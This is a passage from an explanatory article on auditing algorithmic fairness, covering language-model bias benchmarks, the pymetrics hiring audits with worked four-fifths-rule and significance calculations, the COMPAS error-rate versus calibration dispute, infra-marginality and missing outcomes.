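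Some of the excess came from how the prompt labeled the proxies. Replacing the labels "level 1" through "level 4" with arbitrary two-letter codes lowered Qwen's reliance from 27 points to 10 and Sonnet's from 9 to about zero. The models apparently treated a higher level as a sign of greater need even when the examples gave no reason to. This could disadvantage a group whose members tend to have lower values on a scale such as an income band or a credit tier, even if the model encoded no association with the group itself.

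The errors also depend on the type of input. In a test based on real hospital records, changing a patient's insurer and admission source to values typical of another racial group moved Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points on average, with no clear difference from the regression. But when Wu and Xiao made Medicaid a sign of higher risk and changed only the insurer, from Blue Cross to Medicaid, Sonnet's choices moved by 40 points, though the rule justified 10.

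### Whom do models believe?

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tests how much weight models give to what a person tells them. The model guesses which of two urns someone is drawing coloured chips from. It sees one chip, then another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The participant tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model has to judge this for itself. Only the description of the participant changes, for example from "a Black participant" to "a white participant".

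Bayes' rule determines how much weight a report should get. Suppose 70% of the chips in the first urn are red and 30% in the second. A participant who draws a chip and reports its color truthfully 80% of the time will report red with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 for the first urn and 0.38 for the second. If the urns were equally likely beforehand, a red report should raise the probability of the first urn to 62%. A model that estimates the participant's reliability at 50% should leave the probability of the first urn at 50%, because the report would then carry no information.

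Models often chose exactly 50% and hardly ever a number just above it, which suggests that they were refusing to judge the participant rather than expressing strong distrust. Arnold and colleagues call this declining. The table shows four of the ten combinations of model and reasoning effort they tested:

| Model | Declined, Black / White | Trust when not declined, Black / White | Difference in overall trust |
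|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46% / 9% | 0.85 / 0.81 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35% / 47% | 0.99 / 1.00 | +0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% / 73% | 0.93 / 0.93 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% / 0% | 0.91 / 0.86 | +0.05 |

Luna ignored nearly half of what Black participants reported, but an audit that dropped the declined cases, as audits often do, would make it appear to rely on Black participants slightly more. Luna's gap between groups was the widest in the study, and Terra declined White participants more often, so the result does not describe language models in general.

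The exact benchmark also covers only part of the task. It determines how much a report is worth once the model has assumed a reliability for the participant, but the models received no information about it. An answer of 50% could therefore be defensible, but it is much harder to justify giving that answer five times as often for Black participants as for White ones on identical evidence.

Telling the models to be careful made the problem worse. When the prompt warned that reports were not always accurate, Luna at low effort declined 72% of Black participants, up from 34%, and 37% of White participants, up from 13%. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, it declined most participants of every kind. The approach that worked was scoring the model's trust over twelve rounds and revealing after each one whether the report was true. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust was below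 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested this way.

### Should a model use a true group difference?

These benchmarks concern what the evidence supports. People who agree on that can still disagree about whether a decision-maker should be allowed to use the evidence.

Legal eligibility is the clearest case for using group differences. The US military draft has applied only to men, and an employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A model that treats everyone the same gives wrong answers about both. Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models on questions like these in late 2024 and found that those with near-perfect scores on standard fairness tests often failed to recognise such differences. Instructions to avoid bias usually made this worse. Some models correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then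 denied it when told to be fair.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models encode differences between groups but default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. In 28 of 40 comparisons, the best of five methods was to ask the model whether the situation called for treating groups differently before asking for its answer. However, they tested only questions of value, such as whether to increase the number of Black college teachers, so a better score means closer agreement with the benchmark's values, which some people reject.

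Medicine is another strong case, because a patient usually benefits from an accurate estimate of risk. A doctor who ignored age when deciding whom to test for glaucoma would test too many young patients or too few old ones. In hiring, an accurate estimate mainly benefits the employer. With the cruder test in the earlier example, two applicants who both score 70 receive estimates of 64 and 58, and the second may lose the job because of how other people in the same group perform. US law generally forbids employers to treat applicants this way, even when the group difference is real. Low expectations can also discourage people from acquiring skills, which helps make those expectations accurate.

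A defender of statistical discrimination could rightly say that ignoring a real difference between groups leads to worse hires when the employer can learn nothing more about the applicants. But employers usually can learn more. Replacing the crude test with the good one shrinks the gap between the two applicants from 6 points to 2 and improves the estimates for everyone. Doctors have fewer ways to learn more about a patient when a disease has no early signs and age is among the few things they can observe.

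The distinction between medicine and hiring isn't entirely clear. Patients who compete for the same hospital bed are in much the same position as job applicants, since giving one higher priority makes another wait longer. Employers must sometimes take group membership into account, because US law requires reasonable accommodation for disabled workers. A model told to ignore groups in general would handle such cases wrongly. But when Wang, Phan and colleagues encouraged models to recognise group differences, the models also began to treat groups differently where they should not have. Companies that deploy these models will probably have to specify which differences should matter for each kind of decision.

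## What do auditors compute from a system's decision records?

Experiments on invented job candidates can show how a model responds to a name or a stated disability, but an auditor needs a company's decision records to find out what happened to the people it really screened. Hiring vendors rarely share these records. The best-documented exception is pymetrics, a start-up founded in 2013 and bought by another company in 2022. Its clients, mostly large employers, had job applicants play short online games, and its models used the results to recommend some of them. One team of outside researchers reviewed how pymetrics built and tested its models, and said that pymetrics passed. Another team later analysed about 4 million applications and found adverse impact against Black applicants in roughly one in ten positions.

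### How pymetrics built its models

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how pymetrics built a model for each job. The client chose 50 to 100 high performers in that job to play 12 games, one of which involves popping balloons and measures tolerance for risk. The games produced 64 numbers per player, and pymetrics trained the model to distinguish the client's employees from a sample of past players who stood in for the likely applicants. A high score therefore meant that an applicant played like the client's high performers, which is not the same as evidence that the applicant would do the job well.

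The model was not given anyone's race or sex, and Wilson and colleagues found no overt proxies, such as zip codes, in the training data. But the game data still contained some information about groups. The distributions of the 64 numbers differed significantly between pairs of racial groups in 18% or 33% of comparisons, depending on the statistical test, and between men and women in 30% or 47%. A model can combine many such weak signals, as in the earlier example of shops and musical tastes. Training on current employees could make the problem worse if the client had mostly hired from one group.

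To counter this, pymetrics kept a separate set of more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group. It searched for a combination of game measurements that identified the client's employees well and gave the groups in this set similar pass rates. By its own account, it released a model only if every group's pass rate was at least 80% of the highest group's. If no model qualified, it asked the client to choose different employees as examples, or gave up.

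### The calculation for one job

The 80% figure comes from the four-fifths rule in US guidelines issued in 1978. Suppose 400 White and 100 Black applicants for one job have stated their race, and the model recommends 240 of the White applicants and 45 of the Black applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 45%. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, which is below 0.80, so the model's recommendations for this job fail the rule.

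A gap of this size could still be luck. To check, an auditor calculates

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups together (285/500 = 0.57). The bottom of the fraction is the typical gap that chance would produce if the groups had the same true rate. Here it is 5.5 percentage points, and the observed gap is 15, so z is 2.7. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96.

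*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) counts a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. With 80 White and 20 Black applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would be only 1.2, so the position would not count. pymetrics used a chi-square test, whose statistic for two groups is z squared, and Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for small numbers.

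Auditors also exclude jobs or groups with too few people to test. Bommasani and colleagues kept only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, quotes the company's testing guide, which excludes any group that makes up less than 2% of a job's applicants. Neither minimum guarantees a useful test. A position with 27 White applicants and 3 Black ones passes, with a z of 1.95, even if the model recommends 16 of the White applicants and none of the Black ones.

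The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the second group's is centred 0.2 lower. If 50% of the first group clears the threshold, 42% of the second does, a ratio of 0.84. If the threshold is raised so that only 30% of the first group clears it, 23% of the second does, and the ratio drops to 0.78. For this reason, pymetrics tested its models at both the 50th and the 70th percentile. Bommasani and colleagues used a single cut-off, a score of 0.5, although some clients divided the recommended applicants into further tiers. An employer that interviewed only the top tier could have had a larger gap than they reported.

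The rule's legal future is uncertain. In June 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced an opinion against the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law (*Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*). The EEOC has since moved to rescind parts of the 1978 guidelines and projected in its agenda that the change would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Auditors can calculate the same ratios whatever happens, but regulators may give less weight to a ratio below 0.8.

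### Testing hundreds of jobs

An auditor who tests hundreds of jobs will find some statistically significant gaps by chance. If Black and White applicants had identical true selection rates in 772 positions, Black applicants' observed rate would be lower by a z of 1.96 or more in about 19 of them. Comparing each group with whichever group did best in that position produces even more significant gaps, because the best result is often partly luck.

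Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It starts from each position's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m values with a limit of 0.05 × k/m. The auditor then finds the largest k whose p-value is below its limit and counts the first k positions as significant. On average, at most about 5% of the positions counted as significant will be false alarms. The job in the example above has a p-value of 0.0067, which is convincing on its own. Among 772 positions, it would count as significant only if at least 104 positions did, including this one.

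A researcher who wants to know how common adverse impact is should correct for the number of tests. An employer defending one job has run only one test, so it has nothing to correct for. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

### What the 2021 audit covered

Wilson and colleagues audited pymetrics in the summer of 2020. The company gave them its source code, the completed working files for seven client models and the full data for one of the seven. They found that the code calculated impact ratios correctly. They then tried to get a biased model past the company's checks by making up employee data, for example with too many White men. Each time, the software either found a model that met the four-fifths rule or found none.

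Wilson and colleagues also found a weakness in how pymetrics handled skipped parts of games. It filled the gaps with the median value for all players. Black players had more missing values, so the model more often scored them on other people's results. When the researchers repeated the fairness test with six other ways of filling the gaps, the model still met the rule at thresholds up to the 80th percentile.

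They concluded that pymetrics passed. The company had paid for the audit in full before seeing the findings, through a grant to the researchers' university, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for it. The agreed scope limits the conclusion more than these ties do. Wilson and colleagues audited the tests that pymetrics ran on volunteers from its database before releasing a model, and they warned that the volunteers might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job. They did not audit its later tests on real applicants, so an employer could not learn from the audit how its own applicants had fared.

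### Four million applications, position by position

pymetrics later gave Bommasani and colleagues records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.90. With more than 150,000 applications from Black applicants, this gap is far too large to be chance (z is about 41), but the ratio satisfies the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers also reported only aggregate results, with no ratio below 0.8.

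The researchers then tested each position separately:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications sent to the corrected positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
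| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Of the Black applicants, 30.70% applied to at least one affected position. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, says 26% did, but that figure is the share of applications.

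The 82 affected positions made up a tenth of the positions but received a quarter of Black applicants' applications, partly because a low ratio is easier to detect in a position with many applicants. They averaged about 490 applications from Black applicants each, while the other positions tested averaged at most 166. Some of those smaller positions probably had equally low ratios but too few applicants for a significant result.

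Gaps between men and women were much rarer, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one. When the researchers combined race and sex, 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Black women's pooled selection rate was slightly higher than Black men's (53.0%, compared with 52.0%), so this result does not necessarily mean that the models treated Black women much worse than Black men. Splitting applicants into more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate in each position, which lowers the other groups' ratios. For example, White men had the same pooled selection rate as White applicants overall, but their average ratio was 0.92, compared with 0.96 for White applicants overall.

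The researchers also used the records to follow people who applied for several jobs. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, a larger share than independent decisions would produce.

### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose two jobs each have 100 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group 1 recommended | Group 2 recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
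| Job A | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Job B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, and both gaps are statistically significant, but the gaps cancel out completely when the jobs are pooled. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*) that the pymetrics data roughly followed this pattern, with models favouring a group for some jobs and disfavouring it for others.

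The results by position suggest that cancelling only partly explains why pooling hid adverse impact, and that dilution probably mattered more. If large gaps in opposite directions had cancelled out, White applicants should have faced adverse impact in many positions, but they faced it in only four. With dilution, for example, if nine jobs have a ratio of 0.95 and a tenth job of the same size and selectivity has a ratio of 0.60, the pooled ratio is 0.915. Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering had average ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and these came from ten positions or fewer.

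Pooling decisions across jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose a system recommends 80% of applicants from each group for one job and 40% from each group for another. If 150 members of group 1 apply for the first job and 50 for the second, while 50 members of group 2 apply for the first and 150 for the second, the pooled rates are 70% for group 1 and 50% for group 2. The ratio of group 2's rate to group 1's is 0.71, although the two groups have equal rates within each job.

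Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately, as US employment guidelines already call for with a single employer. pymetrics' testing guide also instructs staff to start with the data for one position and location, then repeat the test for every other combination. By contrast, the official example for New York City's audit law appears to combine data from different jobs and employers.

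Testing each job separately can miss a gap that is small in each job but consistent across many. For example, if 50 jobs each have 80 White and 20 Black applicants, with selection rates of 60% and 45% respectively, the gap is not significant in any single job (z = 1.2) but is significant across all 50 (z = 8.6). An auditor can detect this by measuring the gap within each job and then combining the results. This also avoids the false gap that pooling all applicants can create when groups apply to different jobs. Gaps in opposite directions can still cancel out in the combined result, so the auditor needs the separate results as well.

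### What the records leave out

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues had no names to estimate it from, so they excluded these applicants. They expect this made them undercount adverse impact, because they missed some affected applicants and could not test positions where too few people had stated their race.

That is probably right about the totals, but missing answers can also distort the ratio for a single job. Suppose a model recommends 240 of 400 Black applicants and 240 of 400 White applicants, and 160 in each group state their race. If the model recommended 96 of the 160 White applicants but only 72 of the 160 Black applicants, the auditor calculates a ratio of 0.75 and a z of 2.7, even though the full groups have the same recommendation rate. Missing answers could also hide a real gap if recommended Black applicants were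 overrepresented among those who stated their race.

Some evidence suggests that the missing demographic data was not a major problem. pymetrics told Wilson and colleagues that more than 75% of players completed its survey on race and sex, far more than the 40% of applicants whose race appears in the later data. Employers could decide whether pymetrics collected this information, which may explain most of the difference. If an employer refused, its jobs would drop out of the analysis without skewing the results for other employers' jobs. An internal pymetrics study also found that willingness to answer was similar across demographic groups, although it covered only four clients.

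A more serious limitation is that nobody recorded how well the applicants would have done the job. Without outcomes, an auditor cannot calculate true positive rates or check calibration. In the lending example at the start, the impact ratio was 0.33 even though the score was perfectly calibrated in both groups. A low ratio can prompt an investigation, but US law lets an employer defend a selection method by showing that it is job-related. Wilson and colleagues did not examine whether the games predict performance, so neither team's work shows whether the affected models were good at choosing employees. Bommasani and colleagues also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with smaller gaps between groups.

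The records also end with the model's recommendation, so Bommasani and colleagues do not know whom the employers interviewed or hired. They treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, which is reasonable when a position attracts an average of 2,404 applications. Many applicants lived outside the United States, and London was the most common city, so US law would not have covered every position that failed the test. The data are also four years old and come from one company's games, so they cannot show whether newer tools that read résumés with language models produce similar gaps.

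Auditors also cannot tell from an impact ratio why a gap exists. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. Someone close to poverty, for instance, may have good reason to take fewer risks with the balloons. Bana adds that the employees who served as examples were probably not very diverse. Wilson and colleagues raised a third possibility, that the volunteers in the fairness test differed from the real applicants. Any of the three could produce the same selection rates, and Bana stresses that the study has no causal evidence.

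Some of this uncertainty would be fairly easy to reduce. pymetrics could have run each affected model on its original volunteers again. If the model still met the rule there but failed it among applicants, the likely cause would be differences between the volunteers and the applicants. Employers could also follow Bana's advice to let a random sample of applicants past the screen, whatever their scores, and see how they do. That would give an auditor outcomes for people the model would have turned down, which the existing records lack.

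## Why can two audits of the same system reach opposite verdicts?

When decision records include outcomes, an auditor can compare groups' errors as well as their selection rates. But two auditors who compare different kinds of error can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. This happened with COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, reanalysed ProPublica's data and rejected that conclusion.

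### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained scores for 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, kept only the pretrial scores, and searched court records for a new arrest within two years. They counted scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, medium and high scores attracted more interest from supervision agencies. A positive decision here is a higher-risk rating, which is bad for the defendant.

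| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica focused on error rates and found that both kinds of error worked against Black defendants. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of White defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk.

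Northpointe based its reply on the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive decisions that are correct. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants were later arrested again, so the rating was about equally reliable for both groups. *Response to ProPublica*, which the company published under its later name, equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reached the same verdict in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, after finding that COMPAS was calibrated by race.

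In its reply, ProPublica argued that Northpointe had considered errors only from its customers' point of view. A judge who sees a rating wants to know how often such ratings are right, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being labelled a risk anyway. ProPublica confused the two questions in the same article, writing that 45% of Black higher-risk defendants were misclassified. The correct figure is 37% (805 of 2,174), lower than the 41% for White higher-risk defendants.

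### Why the two measures conflict

A short calculation shows why both sides could be right about their numbers. In a group of N people with base rate p, a model makes N × p × TPR true positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true one. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

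FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

In the lending example at the start, the PPV is 80% in both groups. Group 1 has a base rate of 60% and a true positive rate of 80%, so its false positive rate is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 30%. Group 2 has a base rate and a true positive rate of 40%, so its false positive rate is 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 6.7%. Both results match the table in that example.

If two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate but different base rates, the identity implies that their false positive rates differ, except in extreme cases such as a model that makes no false positives. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were arrested again. With those base rates, equal PPVs and true positive rates would have made the false positive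 rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, so the difference in base rates accounts for much of the gap but not all.

ProPublica denied that it had neglected base rates. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* cites a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk rating than White defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later outcome. But the regression, like an error rate, compares people with the same outcome, so unequal base rates can produce a gap in either measure.

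The response also compares likelihood ratios, which divide the true positive rate by the false positive rate. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for White defendants, and ProPublica concluded that White defendants with a higher score were more likely to reoffend. Its own PPVs show the opposite, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a rating raises the odds of a new arrest, and those odds started higher for Black defendants (1.06 compared with 0.65). Multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratios gives odds of 1.70 for Black defendants and 1.45 for White defendants, which match the PPVs.

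A developer can still choose which measure to leave unequal. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the White level, with the PPV held at 59%, would miss around 70% of the Black defendants who are later arrested again, up from 28%. Letting the PPVs differ would miss fewer of them. If both groups had a false positive rate of 33% and a true positive rate of 62%, the PPVs would be 67% for Black defendants and 55% for White defendants.

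Chouldechova suggests that equalizing error rates may be the better choice in at least some cases, because unequal error rates can lead directly to unequal punishment. If a higher-risk rating added 12 months to a sentence, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than White defendants (12 × 0.214, the difference in false positive rates).

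The theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues proved, mentioned earlier, concerns scores before anyone applies a threshold. Its three conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people with the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people without it. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, and therefore

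y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x)

If two groups have different base rates, the same x and y can satisfy this equation in both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Equal base rates, the other exception, make the three conditions compatible but do not guarantee that a score meets them. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The result holds for human judgement as well as for algorithms.

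### The same threshold can produce different error rates

Error rates or PPVs can differ between groups even when a decision-maker holds them to the same standard, though auditors often read such a gap as a sign of a stricter standard for one group. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example. Suppose some White drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 75% chance, while some Black drivers have a 1% chance and the rest have a 50% chance. Police can tell the types apart and search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of searches of White drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers, so an auditor comparing these rates could wrongly conclude that police apply a lower threshold to Black drivers.

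Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A double standard affects people at the margin, close to the threshold, but success rates and error rates also depend on how far everyone else is from it. The same records can even be consistent with discrimination against either group. In another of Simoiu and colleagues' examples, police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. The first group could face a search threshold of 30% while the second faces either 35% or 25%. The group with the lower threshold is the one discriminated against, because police search its members on weaker evidence.

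False positive rates have the same weakness. Suppose 1,000 defendants in a group would not reoffend and a court detains 400 of them, a false positive rate of 40%. Police then start arresting members of this group for minor drug offences, which adds 1,000 defendants who would not reoffend, and the court releases all of them. The false positive rate drops to 20%, but nobody is better off and 1,000 more people have an arrest record. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses a similar case to argue that the rate is a poor guide to a group's well-being.

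They also showed that a developer can equalise false positive rates by making a model worse. They built their own model of violent reoffending from the Broward County data and used a detention threshold of 25%. Its AUROC was about the same for Black (0.76) and White (0.75) defendants, but its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then deliberately ignored more and more of the information that distinguished low-risk from high-risk Black defendants until the false positive rates were equal, at an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than chance.

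Because of infra-marginality, calibrated estimates can also produce unequal PPVs, though people often treat calibration and equal PPVs as the same thing. The police in the traffic example estimate every driver's chance correctly, so their estimates are calibrated, but the PPVs are 75% and 50%. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions with equal PPVs, and shows that if the scores are off by at most some amount, the PPVs will differ by at most twice that amount. In the traffic example, though, police could equalise the PPVs only by searching White drivers who have a 1% chance of carrying anything.

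An auditor who suspects a double standard can compare the outcomes of people whose scores are at the threshold, as *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) recommends. This requires a recorded score and enough people near the threshold. Police officers do not write down a score, so Simoiu and colleagues developed a statistical test that estimates each group's threshold and distribution of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that simply comparing the success rates of searches could mislead in practice. Their test relies on assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions, because search and success rates alone cannot identify the thresholds.

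### Missing and misrecorded outcomes

All of these measures assume that the auditor knows what happened to everyone. But lenders see outcomes only for the people they approve, and courts only for the people they release. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants are identical. In each, 400 would reoffend if released, and a risk tool flags 300 of those 400 and 200 of the other 600. The actual false positive rate is 33% in both groups. Judges release everyone in group 1 but detain half of the flagged defendants in group 2, without regard to who would reoffend. Auditors can observe reoffending only among released defendants. In group 2, 500 of those released do not reoffend, and the tool had flagged 100 of them, so the false positive rate appears to be 20%. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged defendants who reoffend, is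 still 60% in both groups. An auditor comparing false positive rates would conclude that the tool is harsher on group 1, while an auditor comparing PPV would find no difference.

If the records contain no outcomes for people who were turned down, as is usual in lending, an auditor can calculate a PPV but not a true or false positive rate. In the lending example, the auditor would see only that the PPV is 80% in both groups.

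Outcomes can also go unrecorded after someone is released. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people with no new arrest may have reoffended. Suppose judges release everyone in the same two groups, but police catch half of the reoffenders in group 1 and a quarter in group 2. Of the 500 people flagged in each group, 150 in group 1 and 75 in group 2 have a new arrest. The PPV therefore appears to be 30% in group 1 and 15% in group 2. The tool seems to exaggerate group 2's risk because police missed more of that group's crimes.

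The opposite mistake is also possible. If a tool predicts arrests equally well for both groups, it overstates the relative risk of the group that police watch more closely, and an audit based on arrest records will not show this. Medical records cause the same problem when doctors diagnose a disease less often in one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less distorted than arrests for minor offences, but acknowledge there is no easy solution.

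Errors in the data can affect one side's preferred measure more than the other's. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake with screening dates had left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's data. Correcting it lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, which barely changes the false positive and false negative rates but lowers the PPV. If the error rates are held fixed, the identity gives a PPV of about 52% for all defendants, compared with the 61% that ProPublica reported. The mistake therefore barely affected ProPublica's main finding, but it made a higher-risk rating look more reliable than it was.

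### Which measure should an audit use?

ProPublica favours error rates because they show how often a system burdens people who would have done nothing wrong. Chouldechova's sentencing example shows how that burden can fall more heavily on one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that equal error rates can require unequal standards. In their Broward County model, the best way to equalise false positive rates was to set the detention threshold at 17% risk for White defendants and 31% for Black defendants. White defendants would then face detention at a level of risk the court considers acceptable. If victims of violent crime mostly live in the same communities as offenders, Black communities would bear more of the risk from the more lenient threshold.

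This is a strong objection to requiring equal error rates but a weaker one to reporting them. A court may have good reason to keep a single threshold and still need to know that it detains far more harmless people from one group.

Northpointe prefers predictive value or calibration, as do Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a similar view with an example in which people hold coins of known bias. A predictor that reports each coin's true chance of landing heads seems perfectly fair, yet its error rates can differ between two rooms of people. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply that predictions about people can differ morally from predictions about coins and may call for different criteria. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration is not necessary for fairness, since nobody considers an ordinary hiring process unfair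 merely because it lacks calibration.

Calibration is also too easy to satisfy. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood. If 60% of both Black and White residents of a neighbourhood would repay, giving all of them a score of 0.6 is calibrated. With a threshold of 0.7, the bank refuses them all, including people whose income and credit history would show that they are almost certain to repay. If most Black applicants live in such neighbourhoods, the bank can refuse most of them and still pass a calibration audit.

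Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, which can mean using group membership, and apply the same risk threshold to everyone. Women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so applying a single threshold to the score holds women to a stricter standard. An auditor could therefore pass COMPAS on calibration by race and fail it on calibration by sex. The approach requires accurate data on outcomes, which arrest records may not provide, and assumes that mistakes do equal harm to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds might be justified if detention did more harm to one group than to another.

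More recent work suggests that the right comparison depends on why the groups differ. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups. If risk factors mean the same thing in every group but are more common in one, the best model is calibrated but generally has unequal error rates. If a disease looks the same in everyone but is more common in one group, a model that ignores group membership has equal error rates but unequal PPVs. For example, a test that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people has a PPV of 89% where half the patients are sick, and 47% where a tenth are.

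Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison to the usual results by group. The auditor reweights the whole population to match one group on some characteristic, then checks whether the performance gap remains. Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones, and hard cases make up 20% of group 1 and 60% of group 2. The groups' error rates are 9% and 17%, but the gap disappears once both have the same share of hard cases. In the researchers' tests on US census data, differences in other characteristics explained more of the racial performance gaps for models predicting income than for models predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

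The adjustment can also hide a fault. If some cases are hard only because the developer collected too few examples of them, better data could fix the problem, but the controlled comparison would make the gap look like a natural result of the mix of cases. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot always distinguish a badly fitted model from an unavoidable difference, and warn that it may fail when the records leave people out in a biased way, unless the auditor can say how that happened. An auditor should therefore report both the original and adjusted gaps. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) similarly urges evaluators to document their choices, since those choices affect the conclusions. Publishing the four counts for each group, as ProPublica did, lets readers calculate whichever rates they think matter.

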